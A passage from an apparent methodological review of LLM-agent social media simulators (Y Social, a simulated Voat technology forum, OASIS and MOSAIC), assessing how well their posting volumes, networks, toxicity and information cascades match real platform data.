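This limits what experiments on Y Social can show. Suppose a researcher replaces a calm feed with one full of political insults to test whether people would comment more. The new feed can change what agents write, which posts they like and whom they follow. But it has little direct influence on how often they choose to comment, because they make that choice before they see the feed. It can have an indirect effect through mentions, since agents who tag each other more also get more chances to reply. If the number of comments barely changes, the order of the steps may be the reason, so the result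 would be weak evidence about people.

The instructions on tone raise a similar problem. Rossetti and colleagues had reason to discourage politeness, since LLM agents tend to be more respectful than real users. But any rudeness that results is partly due to the instruction, which is the kind of steering that the PIMMUR principle of minimal control is meant to prevent. Comparing two feeds under the same instructions is safer than interpreting the level of rudeness in either one.

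### What the Bluesky data determine

Rossetti and colleagues fitted the share of agents active in each hour to data from Bluesky, which the project's documentation describes as one year of real users' activity. The simulation is therefore set to have quiet and busy hours at roughly the same times of day as Bluesky.

The fit also does not capture which users are active, because an hourly curve gives only their number. If 50 of 1,000 users are active at six every evening, they might be the same 50 people each day or a different 50. The curve is identical whether a small group dominates the platform or activity is spread widely.

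Giving every agent an equal chance of being picked produces something close to the second case. If an average of 4% of agents are active in each hour, an agent can expect 96 active hours over 100 days (2,400 hours), with a standard deviation of √(2,400 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 9.6. About 95% of agents would then have between 77 and 115 active hours. Chance alone would hardly ever make one agent ten times as active as another. A later release, announced in YSocial's *Progress in Motion*, introduced settings that make some agents more likely to be active than others.

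### The demonstration

To show what the software can do, Rossetti and colleagues simulated a general discussion of politics. They started with 1,000 agents and added ten a day for 100 simulated days, ending with 2,000. According to YSocial, which released the data, the feed showed agents popular posts from accounts they followed, and the platform used preferential attachment to suggest whom to follow.

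The released data include the posts that the server recommended to each agent. Researchers can therefore count how many times a post appeared in agents' feeds (its exposure) and distinguish posts that agents ignored from posts they never saw.

The analysis covered posts, comments, hashtags, mentions, reactions, thread length and exposure. One way to separate imposed patterns from emergent ones is to ask whether a pattern would still appear if each agent responded to the same prompts alone. If it would, interaction did not produce it.

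| Quantity | What mainly determines it | Imposed or emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per agent | How many turns the agent gets, and which action the LLM picks from the list | Mostly imposed |
| Hashtags per post | The LLM's writing habits and the prompt | Mostly imposed, unless agents copy each other's hashtags |
| Mentions | The prompt allows tagging; the feed and earlier mentions supply people to tag | The overall rate is largely imposed; who mentions whom is emergent |
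| Likes and dislikes | How many posts agents judge, and how readily the LLM approves | The total is largely imposed; which posts collect them is partly emergent |
| Thread length | The ratio of comments to posts sets the average; the feed and replies to mentions set the differences | The average is largely imposed; the differences are partly emergent |
| Exposure | The length of the feed and the number of readings set the average; popularity ranking sets the differences | The average is imposed; which posts win is emergent |

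The number of views a post gets depends on both the platform's design and the agents' behaviour. If 50 agents an hour each see five posts, the server delivers 250 views an hour. If agents write 25 new posts in that hour, the average is ten views per post, regardless of content. The ranking makes exposure unequal, because a post that happens to receive an early like moves up, more agents see it, and it has more chances to receive another. The researcher built this feedback into the feed, so it would not be surprising if a few posts got most of the views. Which posts those are depends on the agents' reactions and on luck. A single run cannot separate these two influences, but repeated runs could show whether the same kinds of post get the most views each time.

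Y Social states that the choice of follow recommender affects the shape of the network and can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of followers per agent. Since the demonstration used preferential attachment, a few agents with very many followers would be weak evidence that LLM agents form ties as people do.

### Are the posting volumes realistic?

Rossetti and colleagues judged the volume of activity to be as expected. About 80% of the agents wrote more than 30 posts, and agents posted more than they commented.

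The first of these results does not resemble Bluesky. Failla and Rossetti, who also worked on Y Social, collected Bluesky posts from the 13 months up to March 2024. Only 58% of the accounts had posted anything, and among those the median was eight posts and the mean was 99. At most half of the posting accounts can be above the median, so no more than 29% of all accounts had more than eight posts, and the share with more than 30 must be smaller still. The comparison favours the simulation, because Failla and Rossetti's counts include replies and reposts.

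Many Bluesky accounts and many agents were new, and the difference in their time on the platforms is much too small to account for the gap. By the end of the demonstration, agents had been on the simulated platform for about 75 days on average. On Bluesky, half of the users who posted had 50 days or more between their first and last posts.

The 80% figure could result from differences in when agents joined. If every agent posted 0.75 times a day, each would reach 30 posts after 40 days. All 1,000 original agents would reach that total, as would the 600 newcomers who joined in the first 60 days, but the 400 who joined later would not have time. That makes 1,600 of 2,000 agents, or 80%. Other distributions of activity would give the same percentage, so this does not prove that the agents were equally active, but the published figure is what one would expect if they were.

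In that imaginary population, the busiest 1% of agents write about 1.3% of the posts. Activity on Bluesky is far more unequal. Samieyan Sahneh, Nogara and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media*, recorded almost every public action on the site for 56 days around its opening. They found that the number of posts a user wrote in a day followed a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution, with an exponent α of about 2.53. If a power law holds exactly, the share of posts that comes from the busiest fraction *p* of users is

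*p*^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

With *p* = 0.01 and α = 2.53, this is about 0.2. The busiest 1% of people who posted on a given day therefore wrote about a fifth of that day's posts.

The inequality is even more extreme over longer periods. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, examined activity from February 2023 to May 2024 and found a mean of about 90 posts per user, a standard deviation of 1,062 and a maximum of more than a million. Some of the busiest accounts are surely bots or news feeds. Failla and Rossetti found accounts that shared up to 5,000 posts in a day, which they considered unlikely for real people. Removing the bots would shorten the tail but barely change the median, where the simulation looks most wrong.

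When a few users write much of a platform's content, their opinions fill everyone's feeds, and banning ten of them could change the discussion. If 2,000 users all write about the same amount, banning ten would do almost nothing, so a researcher who tested the ban there would probably underestimate its effect on a platform where a few users write much of the content.

The other result, that agents post more than they comment, fits some of the Bluesky data. Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues counted 30.2 million original posts and 20.8 million replies, but the ratio rose from about 1.2 posts per reply on the day before the site opened to everyone to about 2.3 on opening day, as new users arrived and posted. Failla and Rossetti's longer record has roughly 88 million replies and 84 million original posts, assuming no reposts also count as replies. On the Voat forum that Tomašević and colleagues studied,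 comments slightly outnumbered posts. An expectation broad enough to cover all these cases is easy to meet. In Y Social the ratio also depends mainly on which word the LLM picks from the list, so a match is weak evidence about conversation between agents.

Average thread length depends on whether posts without replies are counted. Quelle and Bovet leave them out and give a mean of 4.2 for Bluesky, where the longest thread had more than 300,000 comments. Failla and Rossetti's data give a similar average of 4.4, from 88 million replies in 20 million threads. Dividing those replies by all 84 million original posts, including unanswered ones, gives about one per post. A simulation with one comment per post would therefore seem to have far too few comments if compared with the averages for threads, but about the right number if compared with the average for all posts.

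### Later versions

Since 2024 the developers have changed the parts of the design that made agents too similar. In the current software, now spelled YSocial, the chance that an agent is active follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, so a few agents are active very often and most only occasionally. Researchers can also vary how many actions an agent takes in an active hour and give agents different daily rhythms, such as posting late at night or during office hours. They can fit all these settings to real data. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, for example, Composta, Fontana and colleagues took activity levels from real Twitter users.

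These changes should make a simulated platform much more useful for studying influential users, but they also turn unequal activity into an imposed pattern.

Agents' interests can now change. When an agent engages with a post, it adds the post's topic to its own interests, and it is most likely to post next about the topics it has engaged with most. Topics it hasn't encountered for a while fade from its interests. Accounts called News Pages introduce new subjects by publishing headlines and pictures from real websites, and a second AI model writes descriptions of the pictures so that text-based agents can discuss them. If a simulated population becomes absorbed in a single topic, the researcher has to check how much of this is due to the rule that engagement creates interest.

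The developers have added more recommenders, including ones that favour posts with many comments or posts from users with similar interests. Other programs label each post for toxicity and sentiment. Ecosyste.ms' *Y Social Digital Twin*, a copy of the project's own description, lists a web interface where human users can register and talk with the agents, and a control panel for setting up simulations without writing code. Researchers could use the web interface to give humans and agents the same feed and compare what they do, a test the original demonstration lacked.

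The developers also planned to import data from real platforms. If that data arrived live and automatically, the simulation could change from a digital model into a digital shadow. In the journal version, *YSocial*, Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2026) use the term "virtual twin", but they make bolder claims than before. In 2024 the team presented simulation as a support for studies of real data, not a replacement for them. In the 2026 abstract, they credit LLMs with "enabling accurate simulations of user interactions, content dissemination, and network dynamics". The 2024 demonstration does not support the word "accurate", at least for how much individual users post.

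## A Voat forum simulated thirty times

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues used Y Social to simulate v/technology, a forum on the Reddit-like site Voat, and compared the results with the forum's records. The first version of their paper, from 2025, reported a single run. For the 2026 revision, they ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared these runs with 30 separate 30-day windows of real activity. Readers can therefore see how much the results vary by chance, which they could not see from the 2024 demonstration of Y Social.

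### The forum and its records

Voat's users posted links or text in topic forums, commented on each other's posts and voted on both. Mekacher and Papasavva (2022) report in *I Can't Keep It Up* that the site opened in April 2014 and closed on 25 December 2020, when its owner ran out of money. It advertised itself as a home for free speech, and many members of hateful or conspiracist communities moved there after Reddit banned them.

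A closed site is useful for validation because no company controls access to its history. Mekacher and Papasavva recovered 2.4 million Voat submissions and 16.3 million comments, mostly from a web archive. Mitrović Dankulov, Tomašević and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Platform Aggregated Dataset of Online Communities (MADOC)*, put part of this data into a common format with data from Reddit, Bluesky and Koo. The simulation team took its windows from MADOC. However, nobody can test a new feed on a closed site.

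The technology forum was one of Voat's less hostile forums. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) measured hostility with a classifier that scores each text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Between 2014 and 2020, v/technology averaged 0.136 and Reddit's technology forum 0.133, while v/funny averaged 0.229 and its Reddit equivalent 0.127.

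### How the agents are set up

The team first calibrated the simulation on ten other windows. They then ran the agents on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an open LLM with fewer restrictions than commercial models, which tend to suppress toxic text.

Each agent's profile gives an age between 18 and 60, an education level, two to five interests from a list of ten, and a political leaning. All the leanings are varieties of the American right, with "Anti-Elite Populist Right" the most common at 43%. The profile also sets how toxic the agent should be, on a four-step scale from "Absolutely No" to "Extremely".

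Each agent has a budget of one to ten actions per round, drawn from a truncated Zipf distribution. The first version gives the exponent as 2.5, so the probability of a budget of *k* actions is proportional to *k*^(−2.5). About 76% of agents then get one action, 13% get two and 0.2% get ten.

For every action, the LLM chooses from a menu of three options. One is always to do nothing, and the program draws the other two from posting, sharing a link, commenting, reading and searching, using fixed weights. With the weights in the first version, reading appears on about 90% of menus, commenting and link sharing on about 30% each, and writing an original post on fewer than 3%. The menu therefore limits how often an agent can comment.

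If the LLM picks commenting, the program chooses a thread at random from those the feed recommends and sends the LLM up to three earlier messages from it, and the LLM writes a reply. Each time an agent becomes active, it can also answer a mention without using up its budget.

The agents have no memory. Each prompt to the LLM contains the agent's profile and the text at hand, but no record of what the agent wrote earlier or whom it argued with. Only the threads and each agent's current interests persist, and both are stored on the server.

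At the end of each simulated day the program removes some of the agents that have been inactive longest and adds new ones. The first version started with 50 agents and counted 641 different users by the end, so about 20 newcomers a day must have joined in. High turnover is realistic for Voat. In their study of Reddit's bans, Tomašević and colleagues found that newcomers usually made up 60–80% of active users in six general-interest forums, beside a small group who stayed. (They counted people as newcomers until the next big wave of bans, which could be more than a year away, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.)

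To give the agents something to discuss, the team stored 1,000 links that real users had shared on v/technology. Wikipedia, GitHub and the video site BitChute were the most common sources. When an agent shares a link, the program picks one that fits the agent's interests.

### Posts, users and comments

The table gives the average over 30 runs and 30 real windows, with 99% confidence intervals in brackets.

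| Measure over 30 days | Simulation | Voat | Do the intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 (577–610) | 569 (495–642) | Yes |
| Users | 610 (595–625) | 591 (505–677) | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (36.6–38.0) | 32.7 (27.7–37.6) | Yes |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 733 (601–865) | No |
| Thread size | 2.53 (2.48–2.57) | 2.25 (2.14–2.36) | No |
| Mean toxicity | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) | No |

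Each interval is the mean plus or minus 2.756 × *s*/√30, where *s* is the standard deviation across the runs or windows. The team treats overlapping intervals as approximate agreement but advises caution in interpreting them.

The match in user numbers is the least informative, because it follows from the calibration. The number of opening posts also depends heavily on the action weights and the budgets. These matches mainly show that the forum was stable enough for ten windows to represent thirty others.

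The test is also not very sensitive. The team calculates that 30 runs and 30 windows give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. For the number of users, that is roughly 110, or nearly a fifth of the real average. The simulation narrowly passes on daily active users. Its average is 14% too high, a difference that would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level.

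Comments are a better test because they depend more on interaction between agents, and the simulation produces 23% too many. The calibration windows do not explain the excess, since they had even fewer comments, about 665 on average. One possible cause is that no budget limits agents' replies to mentions, though the team did not test this separately. The extra comments also make threads too large, at 2.53 compared with Voat's 2.25. Thread size includes the opening post, so these values mean about 1.5 comments per post in the simulation and 1.25 on Voat.

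The first version had reported an almost perfect match on thread size, with 2.06 in its single run and 2.09 on Voat. Chance can hardly explain why the match disappeared, because the standard deviation across the 30 new runs was only 0.08, which puts 2.06 almost six standard deviations below the new average. The team had replaced an LLM with 8 billion parameters with the 24-billion one, and this or another change of settings must have lengthened the threads. A good match with one LLM may therefore not hold with another.

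The runs also resemble each other much more than real months do. The standard deviation for opening posts was 32 across runs and 146 across windows, and for comments it was 46 across runs and 263 across windows. This is expected because all the runs share the same settings, while the windows come from years in which Voat went through several waves of migration from Reddit. The simulation reproduces something like an average month, so it can't show how busy or quiet an unusual month would be.

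### The missing heavy users

The top 1% of users wrote 30.4% of the opening posts in a typical window on Voat, but 5.1% in a typical simulated run. With about 600 users, the top 1% is about six people. On Voat, those six wrote about 170 posts between them in a month, nearly one each per day, while their simulated counterparts wrote about five each in the same length of time.

The budgets explain most of this. If every agent is active equally often, the Zipf distribution described above gives the 1% of agents with the largest budgets about 6% of all permitted actions. The simulated share of 5.1% is close to that, so it largely reflects the setting. The calibration matched the average but limited how much the most active agents could do.

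The top 1%'s share is a much more useful measure than a formal test of the distribution's shape, which would have given the opposite impression. The team tested whether the number of opening posts per user was compatible with a power law, and the simulation passed in 27 of 30 runs, while Voat passed in only 9 of 30 windows. By this test, the simulation would seem more realistic than the real forum. In all 30 runs, a power law with a cut-off fitted even better, as one would expect when budgets have a maximum.

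One of Voat's posting rules may also have contributed to the inequality. Mekacher and Papasavva explain that newcomers could comment immediately but could not submit a post until their comments had earned a net score of ten upvotes, and they lost the right to post if their score fell below ten again. Opening posts therefore came from people who had already been active and whom other users tolerated. The simulation's published rules contain no such threshold, so a new agent can post on its first day.

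### Core and periphery

The team drew a network for each run and window, linking two users if one had replied to the other. Many social networks have a core-periphery structure, in which a small, closely connected group is surrounded by many people with few ties. *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Gallagher, Young and Welles, 2020) defines a "hub-and-spoke" form in which the core is dense, ties between the core and the periphery are moderately common, and members of the periphery seldom connect with each other.

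To find the core, the team fitted a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a tie between two users depends only on the groups they belong to. They set the number of groups to two and searched for the division into core and periphery that best explains the observed ties. They used only the largest connected part of each network, because the model makes little sense for users with no path between them.

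Both networks have a core, but the simulated one is much too large, with 19.6% of the users in the connected part compared with 5.1% on Voat. It is also looser. In the first version, where the team reported more detail about the core, a core member had ties to about 9 others in the simulation and 18 on Voat.

| Network measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
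| Average number of ties per user | 2.72 | 2.31 |
| Share of ties held by the top 1% of users | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Connected pairs who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |

The average number of ties per user is fairly similar on Voat and in the simulation, but the ties are distributed differently. A few hubs connect the Voat forum, while many moderately active agents connect the simulated one. A power law fitted the number of ties per user in 28 of the 30 real windows but in only 5 of the 30 simulation runs.

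Clustering, the tendency of a user's contacts to be in contact with each other, is 4.6 times as high in the simulation as on Voat. On a scale from 0 to 1, though, both values are tiny, at about 0.017 in the simulation and 0.004 on Voat, so people don't form close groups of mutual acquaintances in either network.

Part of the gap in clustering may come from the data. In their study of Reddit's bans, Tomašević and colleagues note that the data set records only the post at the top of the thread, not which comment a user was answering. In the first version of the paper, the simulated network includes replies to comments as well as to posts. If the real network includes only ties to the users who wrote opening posts, it will look more like a set of stars, with fewer triangles and a smaller core, than the actual conversations. The revised paper says that it defines ties identically for both networks,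 which would remove the problem if the team also ignored replies to comments in the simulation. The problem would not explain the missing heavy users, because counting a user's opening posts does not require knowing who replied to whom.

The team gives three plausible reasons for the diffuse core: the narrow range of budgets, simplified rules for which posts become visible, and the lack of memory. An agent with at most ten actions can't become the person who answers everyone. Choosing threads at random prevents popular ones from attracting still more replies, as they do when people choose for themselves. An agent that doesn't remember an exchange has no reason to seek out the same person again, which would explain why repeated interactions are too rare. The starting point may also contribute, since each run begins with a new population, whereas any window of Voat data after the forum's early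 days includes established regulars.

### Toxicity in opening posts and replies

The simulation's average toxicity is 0.143, about a fifth higher than Voat's 0.119. This difference alone isn't very worrying, because the averaging method matters almost as much. v/technology averages 0.136 on the same classifier when each active user counts equally, as in the deplatforming study by Tomašević and colleagues. The average also doesn't show that most simulated texts are harmless (the median score is 0.009), while 12.6% score above 0.5.

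The larger error appears when opening posts and comments are separate.

| Mean toxicity | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

Simulated opening posts are 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments are about 15% less toxic than real ones. The two errors partly cancel in the overall average, which is still too high because of the opening posts. If those had been as mild as Voat's, the simulation's overall average would have been about 0.11, slightly below the real one.

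On the real forum, people mostly shared an article with a neutral title and the hostility came in the discussion, whereas the agents started arguing in the opening post. The team attributes this to the instructions for sharing a link, which encouraged agents to disagree with the article and criticise it, and didn't describe the habits of people who select news for others to read. Voat's posting threshold may also have widened the gap between posts and comments on the real forum, because users who annoyed others could lose the right to post.

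This could mislead someone using the simulation to study moderation. A filter that removed toxic opening posts would appear to clean up much of the simulated forum, but it would have removed little on Voat.

The team also examined whether discussions became more hostile as they went on. Toxicity rose slightly with depth in the thread, with a rank correlation of 0.122. When the team shuffled the depths at random but kept posts distinct from comments, the correlations ranged from 0.121 to 0.127, so the difference between posts and comments was enough to explain the rise. Later comments were no more toxic than earlier ones, which makes sense for agents that cannot remember an insult once it has dropped out of view. Whether real discussions on v/technology escalated is unknown, because the data don't show which comments were replies to others.

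### Do the agents discuss the right topics?

The team compared topics using a program that groups texts with similar meanings and represents each group, or topic, by its average position in a mathematical space. They then looked for the Voat topic nearest to each simulated one. They found a counterpart for 99.6% of simulated topics when the program grouped whole threads, and for 90% when it grouped single texts.

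These high percentages mean less than they seem to. The agents' interests came from a list of ten technology subjects and their links came from the forum itself, so a large overlap in topics was to be expected. The measure also only checks whether the simulated topics occur on Voat, not whether Voat's topics occur in the simulation. The first version found 17 topics in the simulation and 655 in the full Voat archive, which covers several years, so most Voat topics had no simulated counterpart.

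The threshold for a match was also lenient, at a similarity of 0.50 or more. In the complete list of matches that the team published for one run, a simulated topic about solar energy and electric cars matched a Voat topic about Tesla and solar power at 0.61. But a simulated topic about medicine and genetics matched a Voat topic about layoffs in Silicon Valley at 0.66, and one about ranked-choice voting matched the same layoffs topic at 0.69. A program generated the topic labels, and they may describe the topics badly. Even so, a measure that rates these pairs as more similar than the two solar energy topics is a poor guide to whether agents and people discuss the same things.

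### Convergence entropy and the three-message window

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's wording. In *BERTs of a feather*, Rosen and Dale (2024) developed a measure of this called convergence entropy and tested it on two-person conversations and two Reddit communities. A low value means a message's wording is easy to predict from an earlier message.

The calculation takes four steps:

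1. A language model turns every word in both messages into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
2. For each word *i* in the later message *x*, the program finds the word in the earlier message *y* with the most similar vector.
3. It converts the distance between the two into a probability *P*ᵢ, which is high when the words mean nearly the same thing.
4. It adds up the results: *H*(*x*; *y*) = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ.

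A word with a close counterpart, say with *P* = 0.9, adds about 0.09 to the total, while a word with *P* = 0.5 adds 0.35. A ten-word reply that echoes the earlier message might score about 0.9, and a more independent one 3.5. A word's contribution falls again once *P* drops below about 0.37, so the formula works only if most words have a fairly close counterpart. Longer messages have higher totals because they have more words, so researchers often divide by length.

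The team applied the measure to exchanges in which two agents took turns. Convergence entropy rose with the distance between messages, and the team links the rise beyond three turns to the three-message reading window. Once an earlier message drops out of the window, the agent can't pick up its words, and any remaining similarity comes from the shared topic or the LLM's general style. The window therefore imposes this pattern, and a ten-message window would presumably move the limit to ten turns.

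The first version offered little evidence about what happens outside the window, because only 17 of its 662 pairs of messages were more than three turns apart. It had more data for comparing speakers. Average entropy was 39.1 between messages by different agents and 40.5 between messages by the same agent, so an agent's messages were no more similar to its own earlier ones than to its opponents'. Without memory, an agent had little to go on except its profile, and that was not enough to give it a recognisable way of writing.

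None of this shows whether the agents adapt to each other as Voat's users did. A direct comparison would require knowing who was answering whom, and the Voat data lack that information below the first level. The team instead used a baseline of conversations from *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics* (Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale, 2025), in which LLMs debated, explained or agreed on questions such as whether golf is a sport. GPT-4o mini generated those conversations, so the agents are compared with an LLM, not with people. The two studies also used different language models to produce the vectors, and Chaiyakul and colleagues warn that the absolute size of the measure is hard to interpret.

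### Testing the explanations

To find out which settings mattered, the team changed them one at a time in shorter runs of ten days. Replacing the agents' profiles with neutral ones had the clearest effect. Mean toxicity fell by 46.7% and the share of texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell by about half, while the numbers of posts and comments hardly changed. Removing only the political leaning lowered toxicity by 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the hostility therefore came from how the profiles described the agents rather than from their interaction.

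The size of this effect may not carry over to the main simulation. The short runs averaged fewer than five active users a day, compared with 37 in the main runs, and their baseline toxicity was 0.459, over three times as high. Even with neutral profiles, it would have been about 0.24, double the level on Voat. The test shows that profile wording can change toxicity greatly, but not that neutral profiles would bring the main simulation into line with Voat. Comments in the main simulation are already milder than Voat's, so lowering toxicity everywhere would widen that gap.

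Some evidence suggests that the budgets contribute to the diffuse core. A flatter Zipf distribution, which gives more agents large budgets, reduced the core's share of the network by 51%, moving it toward the real forum's. However, it also raised the number of posts per day by 80%, so the smaller core may reflect a busier network instead of a more unequal one. A much higher ratio of comments to posts shrank the core by 59%, again with far more activity. Making the LLM's choice of words more or less random had little effect.

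The agents had no memory in any of these tests. The team considers memory crucial for a closer match and proposes a simple form that lets agents remember individual threads. Its account of what memory would fix is reasonable, especially for repeated interactions, but remains a hypothesis until someone runs the same forum with and without memory.

### Larger forums

The team claims only that the simulation's overall patterns resemble those of a forum of similar size. The team designed the daily turnover for small communities and says simulating another forum would require new links and profiles. It expects agents without memory would show the same weaknesses elsewhere, including diffuse cores and hostile opening posts.

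Most forums that interest researchers are far larger. Tomašević and colleagues report in the deplatforming study that Reddit's technology forum had an average of 50,313 active users a month and 46 times as many posts and comments as v/technology. On a forum with 600 users and 20 new posts a day, a regular visitor can read nearly everything, so the feed's ranking may not matter much. With 50,000 users, the ranking determines which few posts most people see. The team has proposed testing whether feeds ranked by popularity would produce the strong hubs that its agents did not form.

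## Replaying rumours and reposts: OASIS and MOSAIC

Y Social's agents cannot repost each other's messages, so the simulated Voat forum had no cascades. Two other platforms do simulate how information spreads. OASIS replays real Twitter cascades with LLM agents, and MOSAIC tracks true and false news through a small invented network. The OASIS cascades were shallower than the real ones, and MOSAIC's agents, unlike people, shared almost no false stories.

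### How OASIS works

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can imitate either X or Reddit. Its environment server does the same job as Y Social's server and also records everything each agent does.

The recommender for X combines posts from followed accounts, which it ranks by likes, with posts from strangers. It gives each stranger's post a score for each reader:

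score = *R* × *F* × *S*

*R* is 1 for a new post and falls as the post ages. *F* depends on the author's follower count, and is 1 for fewer than a thousand followers and 2 for a million. *S* is the similarity between the post and the reader's profile and recent posts, calculated with a language model trained on billions of tweets. A post by an author with a million followers therefore needs only half as much similarity to reach the same score as a post of the same age by an author with fewer than a thousand.

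The recommender for Reddit gives every reader the same ranking, based on a formula that Reddit once disclosed:

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × *t*/45,000

Here *u* and *d* are a post's upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds since December 2005, and the sign is +1, 0 or −1. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 net upvotes ranks the same as one with 10 posted 12.5 hours later.

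Agents have 21 possible actions, including reposting, commenting, muting, searching and doing nothing, and the researcher chooses which are available for each experiment. Unlike a Y Social agent, an OASIS agent reads some posts before deciding what to do, so the feed can affect whether it acts as well as what it writes. It also gives a reason for each decision and remembers earlier posts, actions and reasons. Its instructions state that most of the time it won't feel like reposting or liking anything.

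An activity schedule gives each agent 24 probabilities of getting a turn, one for each hour of the day. Each simulated step lasts three minutes. For agents based on real users, the probability is the user's activity in that hour divided by that of the group's busiest user. If the busiest user posted four times between six and seven and another user posted once, the busiest user's agent gets a turn in all 20 steps of that hour and the other user's agent in about five.

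To reach a million agents, Yang and colleagues started with 196 real users who had many followers and had an LLM invent the rest, drawing ages, professions and interests from population statistics. The invented users follow some of the real ones who share their interests. The agents query the LLM in parallel, and a manager program spreads their requests over many graphics processors. One step with a million agents still took 18 hours on 27 high-end processors, so ten steps, or half an hour of platform time, would take more than a week. With a hundred times as many agents as a 10,000-agent run, the million-agent run needed roughly a thousand times as much processor time per step.

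OASIS is open software, and other teams have reused it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for example, uses OASIS.

### Replaying 198 Twitter cascades

For the replay, Yang and colleagues took 198 cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two rumour-detection data sets. They created an agent for each user from their profile, follower ties and recent posts, and ran the agents on Llama 3 8B, a small open LLM. The agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing. The team then released each cascade's original post and compared 50 steps of simulation with the first 150 minutes of the real cascade.

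They measured the error by taking the difference between the simulated and real curves at each minute, squaring the differences, averaging them, taking the square root and dividing by the real cascade's final value. The result was around 30%. For a cascade that ended with 200 users, that is like being off by 60 users throughout. On average the simulated cascades had about the right size and breadth, but they were clearly too shallow. (The averages can hide errors, because a cascade that is too large cancels one that is too small.)

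The match in size is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the population from the cascade itself. Every agent represents someone who helped spread the message, and the many people who saw it and ignored it have no agents. A rule that made every agent eventually repost would also produce a cascade of about the right size. A harder test would add agents for the people who ignored the message and check whether those agents ignored it too.

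Realistic depth is harder to guarantee by design, and the simulation failed to reproduce it. Yang and colleagues blame their simple recommender and thin user profiles. They think the recommender reproduces a famous account broadcasting to its followers, but not the lesser-known users who pass a message from one circle to the next. Some evidence supports this. When the team removed the recommender and reran 28 cascades, most messages stopped after a single broadcast. The exceptions were some entertainment topics, where fans already followed each other closely. But the team did not show that a better recommender would restore the missing depth.

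They also repeated two of the simulations ten times each. The runs were fairly similar for a post with nothing competing for attention, but only six of the ten stayed close together for a post that competed with 33 others. We may therefore learn little from a single run about a message in a crowded feed.

### Herd effects and group polarisation

The herd experiment follows a 2013 study in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether an early vote on a comment influences later voters. Yang and colleagues gave 116,932 real Reddit comments an initial like, an initial dislike or neither, and let 3,600 agents vote over 40 steps. Comments given an initial like ended up with scores close to those in the human study, but comments given an initial dislike scored much lower than they did with human voters. The agents added more dislikes, whereas people tended to correct an unfair one.

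This is one of the better tests in the OASIS paper because it compares the agents with people. The comparison isn't exact, since the agents and the humans voted on different comments. But a gap that appears after dislikes and not after likes is hard to explain by the choice of comments alone.

In a second experiment, up to 10,000 agents discussed false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. GPT-4o rated how strongly each comment disagreed with the statement. With 100 agents, the initial vote made no difference. With 10,000, agents disagreed more with statements that had started with a downvote. However, the initial vote changed how many agents saw a post as well as how they thought others had judged it, because the recommender's published formula gives a post from August 2024 a score of about 13,000 with one upvote, 0 with no votes and about −13,000 with one downvote.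 The number of posts also rose with the number of agents, so the experiment did not vary population size alone.

In the polarisation experiment, 196 agents discussed whether Helen, a successful writer of popular westerns, should risk her time on a more ambitious novel. The instructions gave every agent a cautious view at the start. Every ten steps, the agents filled in a questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether their answers were more extreme than at the beginning. The answers became more and more cautious over 80 steps, particularly with a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed.

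In social psychology, "group polarisation" means that a group moves further in the direction it already favoured, not that it divides into opposed camps. If all 196 agents become more cautious, they may be more united than before. The experiment also imposed the starting direction, involved no humans and used another LLM as the judge. It had no comparison group of agents that answered the same questions without reading each other's posts, so it can't show that discussion caused the shift.

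### False stories among agents

The usual human benchmark for how false news spreads is a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of 126,000 stories on Twitter. As *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, false news spread faster and farther than true news, largely because of people rather than bots. False stories were more surprising and emotional, which made people more likely to share them.

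In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) found the opposite among LLM agents. Their simulation starts with 50 agents and adds up to two more in each of 40 steps. Agents have detailed profiles and follow each other in a network with a few well-connected hubs. They see posts from accounts they follow and from strangers, with the number of likes, shares and comments. They can like, share, comment on, flag or ignore each post. Their memories fade unless they use them again. An ordinary memory drops out after about four days and an important one after seven.

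About one post in ten was false. The false stories came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists track misinformation, and the true ones from major news outlets. Without moderation, agents running on GPT-4o made 84 shares of 450 true posts and two shares of 50 false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agents made 55 shares of 378 true posts and two of 42 false ones. DeepSeek-V3's agents shared true posts 14 times and never shared false ones. Across the three models, that is 13 shares per hundred true posts and three per hundred false ones.

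The direction is the same for all three LLMs, but it is based on four shares of false posts. The team also favoured non-political articles when collecting true news, and the true stories were from early 2025, while the false ones were from 2024 or earlier. Agents might have preferred the true stories because they were newer or less political.

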